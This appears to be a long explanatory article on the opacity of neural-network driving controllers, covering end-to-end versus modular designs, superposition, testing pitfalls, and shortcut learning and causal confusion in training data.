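# Why neural-network controllers in cars, ships and aircraft are opaque, and how their decisions are explained

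## How a neural network drives a vehicle, and who has to understand it

A neural-network controller is software that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into a path, or directly into steering, braking and throttle commands, using a neural network for some or all of the work. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Cars rely on these controllers most heavily, while ships and aircraft use them for narrower jobs. An engineer can print every number inside one of these networks and record its inputs and outputs, yet still be unable to say why the car braked. This problem is called opacity, and the field of explainable AI has produced many methods that aim to reduce it.

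### What a network computes

A neural network is built from units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum z and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. In symbols, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x holds the inputs, W the weights, b the constants and f the non-linear function. The first layer takes in pixels or laser distances, and the last produces, for example, a steering angle. Without f, any stack of layers could be reduced to one weighted sum, and no weighted sum of pixel values can reliably tell a pedestrian from a lamp post.

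A network's weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts from random values, runs an example through the network and measures the error with a loss function, such as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for all the weights at once, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and training moves each weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions the network works, but its weights come with no description of what each one does.

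ALVINN, a road-following network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, was small enough to describe in full. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* lists 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs represented turns ranging from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the one with the highest activation. After half an hour of training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system built by colleagues drove the same course twice as fast, but it ran on a faster computer and had taken many months to tune.

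ALVINN was also small enough for Pomerleau to interpret its weights by inspecting them. The hidden units became templates for whole roads when all the training roads had the same width, and detectors for a single road edge when the widths varied. In Pomerleau's words, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". Replacing the laser image with a constant, obstacle-free one made no noticeable difference to the driving, so even for this small network, the list of inputs was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

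The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network on about 72 hours of recorded human driving to reproduce the driver's steering from the image of one front camera. The network had some 27 million connections but only 250,000 separate weights, because most of its layers apply the same small grid of weights across the whole image. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The team did not explicitly train it to detect road edges, but its early layers responded to the outlines of roads. The team could not clearly separate the part of the network that extracts features from the part that steers.

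### Separate modules or one network

Self-driving projects have traditionally built a chain of separate modules instead. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser) data into a list of objects: one pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, two metres to the right of the lane, not moving. Prediction assigns probabilities to what may happen next, for instance a one-in-five chance that the pedestrian steps out. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control works out the brake pressure and steering angle needed to follow that plan. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) adds localisation, the step that fixes the vehicle's own position. Any of these modules may contain a neural network, but an engineer can read the messages between them and, after a needless stop, find the first one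 that was wrong.

Dividing the driving task among separate modules has drawbacks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may get better at detecting objects in ways that hardly help the planner, and that each hand-over between modules loses information from the raw sensor data. An end-to-end model instead uses one network to map sensor data to a path or to commands. Training passes the error in the final output back through every layer, so the intermediate layers also adapt to the driving task. The network need not contain the readable messages that separate modules pass to each other, which is one source of opacity.

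In practice, the term "end-to-end" is used loosely. Guan and colleagues apply it to many systems that still produce maps, object lists or forecasts along the way, as long as training ties those outputs to the final plan. Someone who wants an explanation therefore learns little from the label. They learn more from knowing which intermediate outputs an engineer can still read and whether the chosen path depended on them.

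Tesla's design is close to the pure form. A text by the company's head of AI, reprinted by Futu News, describes one network that takes in camera pixels, motion signals such as speed, audio, maps and navigation data, and outputs control commands. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the chief executive of Wayve, a rival developer, agreed that a similar summary fits Wayve's design "at a very simple level". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla sells its system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States and now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Tesla has also moved beyond supervised driving: in September 2026 it put the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese-language history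 of the programme.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driverless cars in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Like Tesla, it trains its model end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stressed. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road map. It also describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the network proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs. The company's head of onboard software made a similar argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to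 self-driving* (2026).

Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and its own description weakens it a little, since the validation layer also uses AI and may itself need explaining. The design has not prevented odd failures either. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways until it shows that its cars detect and respond to such situations. The cars still make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

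Outsiders can inspect openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, far more closely than either company's software. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts its current model to follow routes and lists about 382 million weights, some 1,500 times as many as NVIDIA's steering network had. In this version, a short rule outside the network sets the target speed to the smallest of three values: the cruising speed, a limit for the curve ahead, and a limit that depends on the vehicle in front. Removing the last of these raised at-fault front-end collisions from 15 to 76 in 433 simulated scenes. So if this car slows behind a lorry, part of the explanation is a line of code that anyone can read, but the rule relies on the network's estimate of the lorry's position and speed, which is as opaque as the rest of the network.

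### How a driving network learns

In imitation learning, the examples come from a human driver or from another program that already drives well. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output in each recorded situation as close as possible to what the driver did. ALVINN was soon trained this way too. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that it learned from under five minutes of a person's driving and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

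The method is known to leave networks poor at recovering from errors, because good drivers rarely drift towards the ditch and their recordings hardly ever show how to get back. A small error takes the network into a situation it has few examples of, where it makes a larger error, and so on. NVIDIA's team mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the centre one, treated their images as views from a car that had drifted, and paired them with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. A more general remedy is to let the half-trained network drive in a simulator while a teacher program supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. Gao and colleagues did this and found that those corrections accounted for most of the improvement from their training in simulation.

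Reinforcement learning does not need examples of correct driving. The network drives in a simulator and receives a reward, a number that goes up for progress and down for collisions or harsh braking. Training makes the choices that led to a high total reward more likely. Waymo trains its driver this way, in addition to using recorded driving. The network can learn manoeuvres that no human demonstrated, so there may be no human driver who could explain them, only a reward formula and an enormous number of simulated trips.

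Both methods have difficulty when a scene has more than one good answer. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer straight at the obstacle. ALVINN had a similar problem at forks in the road, where it could favour two very different directions and its choice flickered between them. Many current planners therefore propose a set of candidate trajectories, give each a score S, and follow the one with the highest score. The score may combine collision risk, staying on the road, progress along the route and comfort. The planner in *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the system's own object detection and an overhead map of the scene to discard candidates that seem likely to hit something or leave the road.

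Scoring lets an engineer inspect the rejected paths. If the score has separate terms, the engineer can also see, for example, that the path to the left was rejected for its collision risk score. Often, though, a network produces the terms as well, and then the engineer can see that a path scored badly on collision risk but not what in the scene caused the bad score.

### Testing on recordings and testing by driving

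Open-loop testing feeds the model recorded sensor data and compares the path it plans with the path the human driver took. It is cheap and repeatable, but the model's plans don't affect the data it receives, because every frame comes from the recording. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and each decision changes the sensor data it receives next.

Tests on recorded drives and tests in closed-loop simulation can give very different results. Gao and colleagues ran DrivoR, a trajectory-scoring planner, on both. On the main measure of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, it scored 93.7 out of 100, the highest of the models they compared. In their closed-loop simulator, it failed 217 of 433 scenes by causing a collision, leaving the road or straying from the route. Their own model scored lower on NAVSIM, at 88.5, but failed only about 35 scenes in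 the simulator.

Part of that gap arises because their model had trained in the simulator, while DrivoR had never been exposed to its reconstructed images. As they acknowledge, the result therefore measures unfamiliarity as well as driving skill. The simulator is also only partly closed-loop, because the other cars replay their recorded movements. A model that stops correctly but sets off late can be hit from behind by a car that does not react to it. Waymo describes a simulator in which the surrounding traffic does react. Even with those reservations, a good match with recorded driving is weak evidence that a model can drive. Explanations based on recorded frames need the same caution, since an input that barely changes the planned path on those frames may still determine where the vehicle ends up after the model has driven for ten seconds.

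### Ships and aircraft

At sea, neural networks mostly detect and classify vessels and buoys in camera images. Conventional algorithms, which can encode the international collision regulations on who gives way to whom, usually choose the ship's course. Researchers have also trained reinforcement-learning controllers to choose the course, largely in simulation.

Airliner design is even more conservative. Autopilots follow control laws that engineers derived from the equations of flight. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, runs on hand-written logic. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that an optimisation program calculated in advance. Because the table takes up a lot of memory, researchers have trained small neural networks to stand in for a version of it. Otherwise, neural networks in aviation appear mainly in drones and in camera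 systems that find the runway.

### Who needs an explanation

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes developers who debug a system, users who must decide how far to trust it, and regulators who audit and certify it. It also raises the question of liability after an accident. Atakishiyev and colleagues specifically mention backup drivers. These people have different amounts of time and ask different questions.

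A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of an automated car and must step in if it errs, wants to know whether it will stop for a child on a crossing. The driver needs the answer within a second or so, and a causal explanation would come too late to help. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes Tesla's latest display, which shows the car's planned turns and parking spots. The display gives no reasons for them, but a safety driver may not need reasons to decide whether to step in.

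A ship's officer or a remote operator ashore often has minutes to react. They need to know what the vessel will do next, and whether that complies with the collision regulations and matches what the other ship's crew expects.

An engineer needs to know whether to fix the training data, the reward, the network or a rule at the end of the chain. An explanation that points to the wrong one wastes weeks of work and leaves the fault in the fleet. An accident investigator uses the logs to work out what caused a single event, usually by asking what would have had to be different for the crash not to happen. The certifier has the hardest job, because it concerns situations that have not occurred yet. When California demands evidence about construction zones in general, an account of what went wrong near San Francisco on 5 November can be only part of the answer.

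A display for the safety driver is adequate if it correctly predicts what the vehicle will do in the next few seconds, even if it leaves out the causes. Engineers, investigators and certifiers need an explanation that gives the real cause, and the first obstacle to finding it is the size of current networks.

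## Opacity from size and from the way networks store information

A network is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced an output, even with all its weights, activations and sensor data, and as many repeat runs as they want. An engineer who understands why a car braked can say, without running the network again, which changes to the scene would have kept the car moving and which would have made no difference. A list of the several billion multiplications that led to the brake command, in order, is a complete and true answer to why the car braked, but it is useless for this purpose.

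Secrecy is a different problem. Outsiders cannot study Tesla's network because Tesla keeps it secret, but publishing it would only give them the access Tesla's own engineers already have. In 2026 NVIDIA published all 34 billion weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, a model that turns camera video into a path for the car, under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Anyone can now read the weights, but reading them does not reveal why the model chose a particular turn.

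Opacity is also different from randomness and unreliability, so a published network can be deterministic and accurate and still be opaque. Alpamayo 2 Super draws random numbers when it generates a path, so two runs on the same video can produce different paths. NVIDIA's example code fixes the random-number generator's starting value, or seed, so that a run can be repeated, but the engineer then gets the same unexplained path every time. Anyone can understand a hand-written rule that brakes for every shadow, even though it is unreliable. A network might drive for years without a mistake and leave its engineers unable to explain any of its decisions.

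### How large driving networks are

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. ALVINN, in which every unit fed every unit of the next layer, had about 36,600 weights (1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46). NVIDIA's 2016 steering network had 250,000 parameters. *DRIFT* (2026) presents a research model designed to be compact, with 255 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as NVIDIA's network and two-thirds as many as the openpilot model.

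The largest models have far more parameters than that. NVIDIA (2026) lists 8.2 billion for the main part of Alpamayo 1.5 and 2.3 billion for the part that produces the path. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that version 15 of Tesla's software would increase its parameter count tenfold (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD v15*, 2026). When Tesla released it in the United States in November, the Chinese-language account 人间百味集 reported an increase from one billion to ten billion (*特斯拉在美推出FSDv15 参数增至100亿*, 2026).

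Alpamayo 2 Super is larger still, but NVIDIA offers it partly so that developers can distil it, or train a smaller model to imitate it, and run the smaller model on the car's computer. *AutoMoT* (2026), which presents another model combining vision, language and action, acknowledges that running models of this size on board still takes a lot of computing resources.

At one weight per second, a person could read the 2016 network in just under three days and a ten-billion-parameter network in about 317 years. Even reading every weight in the smaller network, though, would teach them almost nothing about how it steers.

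### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

Suppose a unit with two inputs controls a car's brake. Input a is 1 if there is something in the lane, and b is 1 if the car is closing on it fast. The unit sets the brake to max(0, a + b − 1). If b is 0, changing a from 0 to 1 does nothing. If b is 1, the same change takes the brake from 0 to 1. The weight on a is 1 in both cases, so you can't tell what a does from its weight alone. There is also no obvious way to divide the credit between the inputs when the car brakes, because setting either input to 0 releases the brake completely, so each seems to account for all of the braking.

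A network of such units behaves like an ordinary weighted sum as long as no unit switches on or off. Each pattern of on and off units has its own formula. Twenty units allow about a million patterns, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most never occur in practice, but an engineer cannot tell from the weights alone which ones matter on the road.

The same driving behaviour can also come from different weights. Since max(0, 2z) equals 2 × max(0, z), doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's response to every input unchanged. Some layers pass on their sums without applying a non-linear function, and their numbers can be changed in many more ways without affecting the network's responses. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one can multiply the contents of such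 a layer by any invertible matrix M and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹. Every unit in the layer then holds a different number, but the model behaves the same. Transformers such as Alpamayo 1.5 carry information from layer to layer in this form.

Pomerleau could interpret ALVINN's weights because its hidden units took their inputs directly from the image. In a deeper network, most weights connect hidden units to other hidden units, and interpreting them requires knowing what those units represent.

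### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "car ahead". If each feature had its own unit, engineers could label each unit and then follow the connections between them. Some units in image networks do respond to a single feature, including well-studied curve detectors, but many others respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

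In their account, each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across the layer. When several features are present, their patterns add up. A layer of two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

If a layer of two units represents three features (pedestrian, stop sign and wet road), the most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for the stop sign and (−0.5, −0.87) for the wet road. These numbers can be negative because they are sums that have not yet passed through max(0, z). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

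With only a pedestrian in the scene, the activations are (1, 0). The pedestrian read-out is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The stop-sign read-out is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0, and the wet-road read-out becomes 0 in the same way. All three read-outs are correct, even though the network has only two units to store three features. If a stop sign is also in the scene, the activations become (0.5, 0.87), and the pedestrian and the stop sign each read out as 0.5 instead of 1.

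| In the scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pedestrian read-out | Stop-sign read-out | Wet-road read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wet road | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and stop sign | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features, so no single label fits it. Suppose a later layer brakes when the pedestrian read-out exceeds 0.6. The car then brakes for a pedestrian on an open road but not for one standing next to a stop sign. This happens because two directions overlap, but an engineer might conclude that the network had learned something odd about stop signs. The problem is worse in the last row of the table, where the layer holds identical numbers for the scene with everything in it and the empty one, so no later computation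 can distinguish them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point using the same geometry in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Training can still favour this arrangement if the features are rare. If each appears independently in one scene in a hundred, two or more coincide in only about three scenes in 10,000. If the network instead gave the pedestrian and the stop sign a unit each and dropped the wet road, it would make an error in one scene in a hundred. If each feature appeared in half of all scenes, two or more would coincide half the time and sharing would work badly.

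Elhage and colleagues saw this shift when they trained small networks to store five features in two units, with errors on some features penalized more than errors on others. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two with the largest penalties, one in each unit. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

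Wider layers can pack features with much less interference. For d directions of equal length in m units, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))), on a scale where 1 means two directions coincide. For three features in two units, this bound is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement reaches, so no other arrangement can do better. For 10,000 features in 1,000 units, the bound is only 0.03, although small overlaps can add up when many features are active together.

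Pedestrians and stop signs are probably too common in city driving to share units like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training gives a feature a clean direction only if mistakes about it add enough to the loss. A mattress on the motorway is rare, so mistakes about it add little to the average loss unless engineers give such scenes more weight. The hazards an accident investigator is most likely to ask about may therefore be among the hardest to find in the network.

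Superposition also complicates the connections between units. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values with fewer units than it would need if each feature had its own. Shi and colleagues describe a pattern in this network in which a feature excites an unrelated output and another unit suppresses that output to cancel the error. An engineer who found the first connection in a driving network but missed the second could mistake the first for a rule the network uses to drive.

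It is uncertain how much of this happens in driving networks. Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models and wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues review one indirect test on language models. A theory based on superposition predicted that one part of the error would fall in inverse proportion to the layer's width, which is an exponent of 1. The measured exponent was 0.91, a decent match, but Shi and colleagues note that this does not identify the mechanism throughout the network.

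When a network has more features than units, some units must respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle. But a unit that responds to several features is not enough to prove superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the units, so that both units respond to both features even though the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which several features ended up on one unit because of the random starting weights, even though there were plenty of spare units. Making a network wider would not necessarily separate such features.

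In all these cases, an engineer needs to know the directions, but a trained network does not come with a list of them. Engineers can try to estimate them from recorded activations, for example with sparse autoencoders.

### Modules trained as one

Engineers can run tests at the interface between two modules. They can write an object list by hand, with one pedestrian 18 metres ahead, give it to the planner and check that the planned speed drops. They can also compare the perception module's list with measured positions. But errors still pass from one module to the next and accumulate, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and this is part of the case for end-to-end models.

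Tesla gave up some of this readability in 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that it replaced hand-written commands with an end-to-end network, first for city driving and then, at the end of September, for motorways. After the switch, engineers could no longer look for the line of code that had slowed the car, because there was no such line.

Joint training can prevent engineers from testing a network's parts separately, even if those parts are still visibly distinct. In Alpamayo 2 Super, a part with 32 billion parameters interprets the video and produces an internal representation, which is a large set of activations. A second part, with two billion parameters, turns this representation into a path. Nobody can write out by hand the activations for "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead", or say after a bad turn what the correct activations would have been, so it is hard to tell which part was at fault.

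The meaning of those activations can also change with training. In a modular system, "18 metres" has to mean 18 metres because the planner's designers relied on it. Two parts that are trained together can adapt to each other, so the numbers passing between them can change completely without changing how the car drives, as when one part applies the matrix M and the next applies M⁻¹. A test that engineers write for one version may therefore be useless after the next round of training.

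To address this opacity, NVIDIA built Alpamayo 2 Super so that it can generate written reasons and short labels such as "yield" or "stop" alongside the planned path. According to NVIDIA, the written reasons help developers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. They can help only to the extent that the path depended on them, and the part of the model that generates the path works from the internal representation.

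### Whether size is the cause

Even very small networks can be hard to understand, so size alone does not explain opacity. *AlgZoo*, a collection published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), provides examples. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The researchers fully understood a network with ten parameters that handles lists of two numbers. They divided all possible inputs into six regions, worked out the network's formula in each, and calculated that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. They "more-or-less" understand a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers, which took more ingenuity to analyze.

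ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. They could no longer analyze it region by region, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. They worked out what five of the units do; one, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But most of the other eleven have too many connections for the researchers to isolate their roles, and in January 2026 ARC was still presenting the network as an open challenge.

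ARC wants to derive a network's accuracy from its weights, and for practical purposes to do so at least as efficiently as by testing the network on random examples. Explaining why a car braked on one occasion requires much less. ALVINN had about 85 times as many weights as ARC's 432-parameter network, but Pomerleau still learned something useful by looking at them, partly because he was asking an easier question. Even so, ARC specialises in this work and could not fully explain what its network's 432 parameters do.

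A very large lookup table can be far easier to read than a neural network. The table of advice that ACAS X uses in aircraft covers an enormous number of situations, but an engineer who wants to know why the system told a pilot to climb can find the entry for that situation. Neighbouring entries show how much the other aircraft's height or speed would have had to differ for the advice to change. The table does not show why climbing was the best choice, which depends on the penalties that its designers gave to the optimisation program. But each entry's position shows which situation it covers, and an engineer can correct one entry without changing the rest.

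This works because the inputs are few and have names. A table for ALVINN's camera image would need 2⁹⁶⁰ entries even if every pixel were only black or white, so a system that works from raw images needs something like a network. The small networks used in place of a version of the aircraft table have no separate, labelled entries, so they are harder to read than the table even though they are smaller.

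Size explains why nobody can check a driving network by hand and why any method of reading one has to be largely automatic. Even with such a method, a larger network takes much longer to read. But interaction between units was enough to defeat a careful reading of the 432-parameter network, and two small networks trained together lose the interface between them just as two large ones do. Distilling a 34-billion-parameter model into one that fits in a car means it takes less computation to run, but there is little reason to expect the smaller model to be easier to understand. Superposition could make it harder to understand if it has to keep most of the same features in fewer units.

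## Opacity from incomplete and biased training data

A network can also be opaque because of the data it learned from. Training favors any rule whose outputs match the recordings. If several rules match equally well, engineers can't tell from the recordings which one the network learned, even if they collect more of the same kind. They then have a network that passes every test they have tried, but they don't know why.

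Suppose a training set contains 1,000 frames of red lights. The human driver stopped in all of them, and in 950 there was already a stopped car ahead. A network that stops only for stopped cars is right in 95% of these frames, but it runs the light whenever there is no stopped car ahead.

A score of 95% would not show that the network is responding to the stopped car instead of the light, because a network that responds to the light but misreads one in 20 at random would get the same score. Engineers normally test on held-out frames, which they set aside from the same recordings. About 95% of those frames also have a stopped car ahead, so both networks would again score about 95%.

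Training penalizes the faulty rule because its errors in 50 frames increase the loss. But a network can correct those errors without learning anything about lights. If all 50 frames come from three junctions, it can learn to stop for stopped cars and also wherever the buildings at those junctions appear. That rule is 100% accurate on the training frames and on held-out frames from the same places.

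| What makes the network stop | Car ahead (950 frames) | First in queue (50 frames) | Overall score | First in queue at a new junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Red light, misread one time in 20 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Stopped car | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Stopped car, or one of three familiar junctions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Stopping only for stopped cars is a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data by relying on a correlation and fails when that correlation breaks. An engineer could expose it by scoring the network separately on the 50 first-in-queue frames, but would first have to suspect that position in the queue mattered.

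### Causal confusion

A network that learns by imitating a driver can mistake something that merely accompanies the driver's action for its cause, an error known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic driving example, a hypothetical car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from that light. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it never starts braking. If engineers cover the dashboard, an identical network has to learn to brake from seeing a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

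Held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake because a human was driving in those too, and the light still followed the human's braking. The recordings show how often the driver brakes when the light is on, written p(brake | light on). To drive safely, the network must learn how often the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand, which statisticians write as p(brake | do(light on)). The driver would carry on as before, but no recording contains that experiment. With n possible causes, there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs the driver might have been responding to, or about a million for 20 inputs.

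De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this lowered the network's error on held-out recordings but also lowered its score when it played. They also reprint results from a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although those figures varied a lot.

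*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this tendency to repeat the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of causal confusion. In driving data, repeating the previous action would usually be correct, since a car that was standing still a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still standing.

Most remedies add information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with many different subsets of its inputs hidden, then compared the subsets by letting the network act or by asking an expert about the situations where they led to different actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network towards the relevant parts of the image. This should help the network respond to pedestrians, but drivers also look at their dashboards, so the records may guide it towards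 those too.

### Planning from the car's own speed

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a planner on this dataset without camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, it had about 283,000 parameters, slightly more than NVIDIA's 2016 steering network.

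Over the next three seconds, the blind planner's path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD-Base, a leading planner that used cameras. The blind planner's paths hit something slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model "an impractical toy".

The toy model's turn command was based on where the human driver went in the following three seconds, so it leaked part of the answer. Without it, the error was 0.35 metres. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past positions also came from a human driver. They removed those positions, kept the command, and also got 0.35 metres. The error stays low mainly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where a car that keeps its current speed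 and direction will usually end up close to the recorded path.

This proves that a shortcut was available, but not that camera-based planners used it. To find out, Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its object detection collapsed, but the average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

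The speed result is weaker evidence than the blank images, because a car going half as fast should take a shorter path. VAD still made some use of its cameras, since blanking the images raised the share of its paths that hit an obstacle from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed a kerb from 2.47% to 3.71%.

On most of these frames, VAD's planned path hardly depended on the objects it had detected. This is easy to miss because VAD also outputs its detections, and an engineer who saw a pedestrian correctly marked on the screen would naturally assume that the path allowed for that pedestrian. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that experiments like this leave open whether a hazard is missing from the network's internal representation or is present there without affecting the path. Engineers would need to work on perception in the first case and planning in the second, but the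 output looks the same in both.

The dominance of straight driving in the data can also mislead engineers about which parts of a design are useful. When Li and colleagues trained their simple planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Because turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes, the average collision rate rose, and a team that looked only at that average would have removed the map training.

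Newer benchmarks reward this shortcut less. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that on NAVSIM, a planner that knows only the car's own motion and has no view of the road still scores 65.6 out of 100. The paper's camera-based planner scores 86.4, and the human driver scores 94.5.

### Dependence on irrelevant road users

Networks that do respond to other traffic may respond to the wrong vehicles. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people review each of a large set of Waymo recordings and mark every road user that might influence a human driver. They counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted all the others and used several models to predict where the Waymo car would go. A human driver would have driven the same way in the original and edited recordings.

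Each model proposed six paths, and Roelofs and colleagues measured how far the best of them was from the real one. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by 25% to 38%, depending on the model. In most scenes the error barely changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight metres. In one scene, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road.

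The effect was barely visible in overall averages. The average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because its predictions improved in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the increase in the others. The error typically changed by 0.141 metres in either direction.

Some models may have been using parked cars to locate the road, even though they had a detailed map. But streets with 87% of their road users missing are also unusual, so the models may have had little training on them. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change across the models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres, so the number of road users deleted explains a good part of the result. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that removing vehicles at random made simulated driving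 worse, although it should have made the task easier.

Either way, this makes an accident investigator's job harder, because the cause of a bad turn could be a row of parked cars that no witness would think to mention.

### Teachers that see more than the learner

In simulators, the teacher that a network learns to imitate is often a program with access to the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. It can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The network gets only the sensor data, so in its training example the car brakes for no visible reason. To reduce its error on that frame, the network has to link the braking to something in the sensor data, perhaps the van. The resulting rule would make little sense to anyone who did not know that the teacher had braked for a hidden pedestrian.

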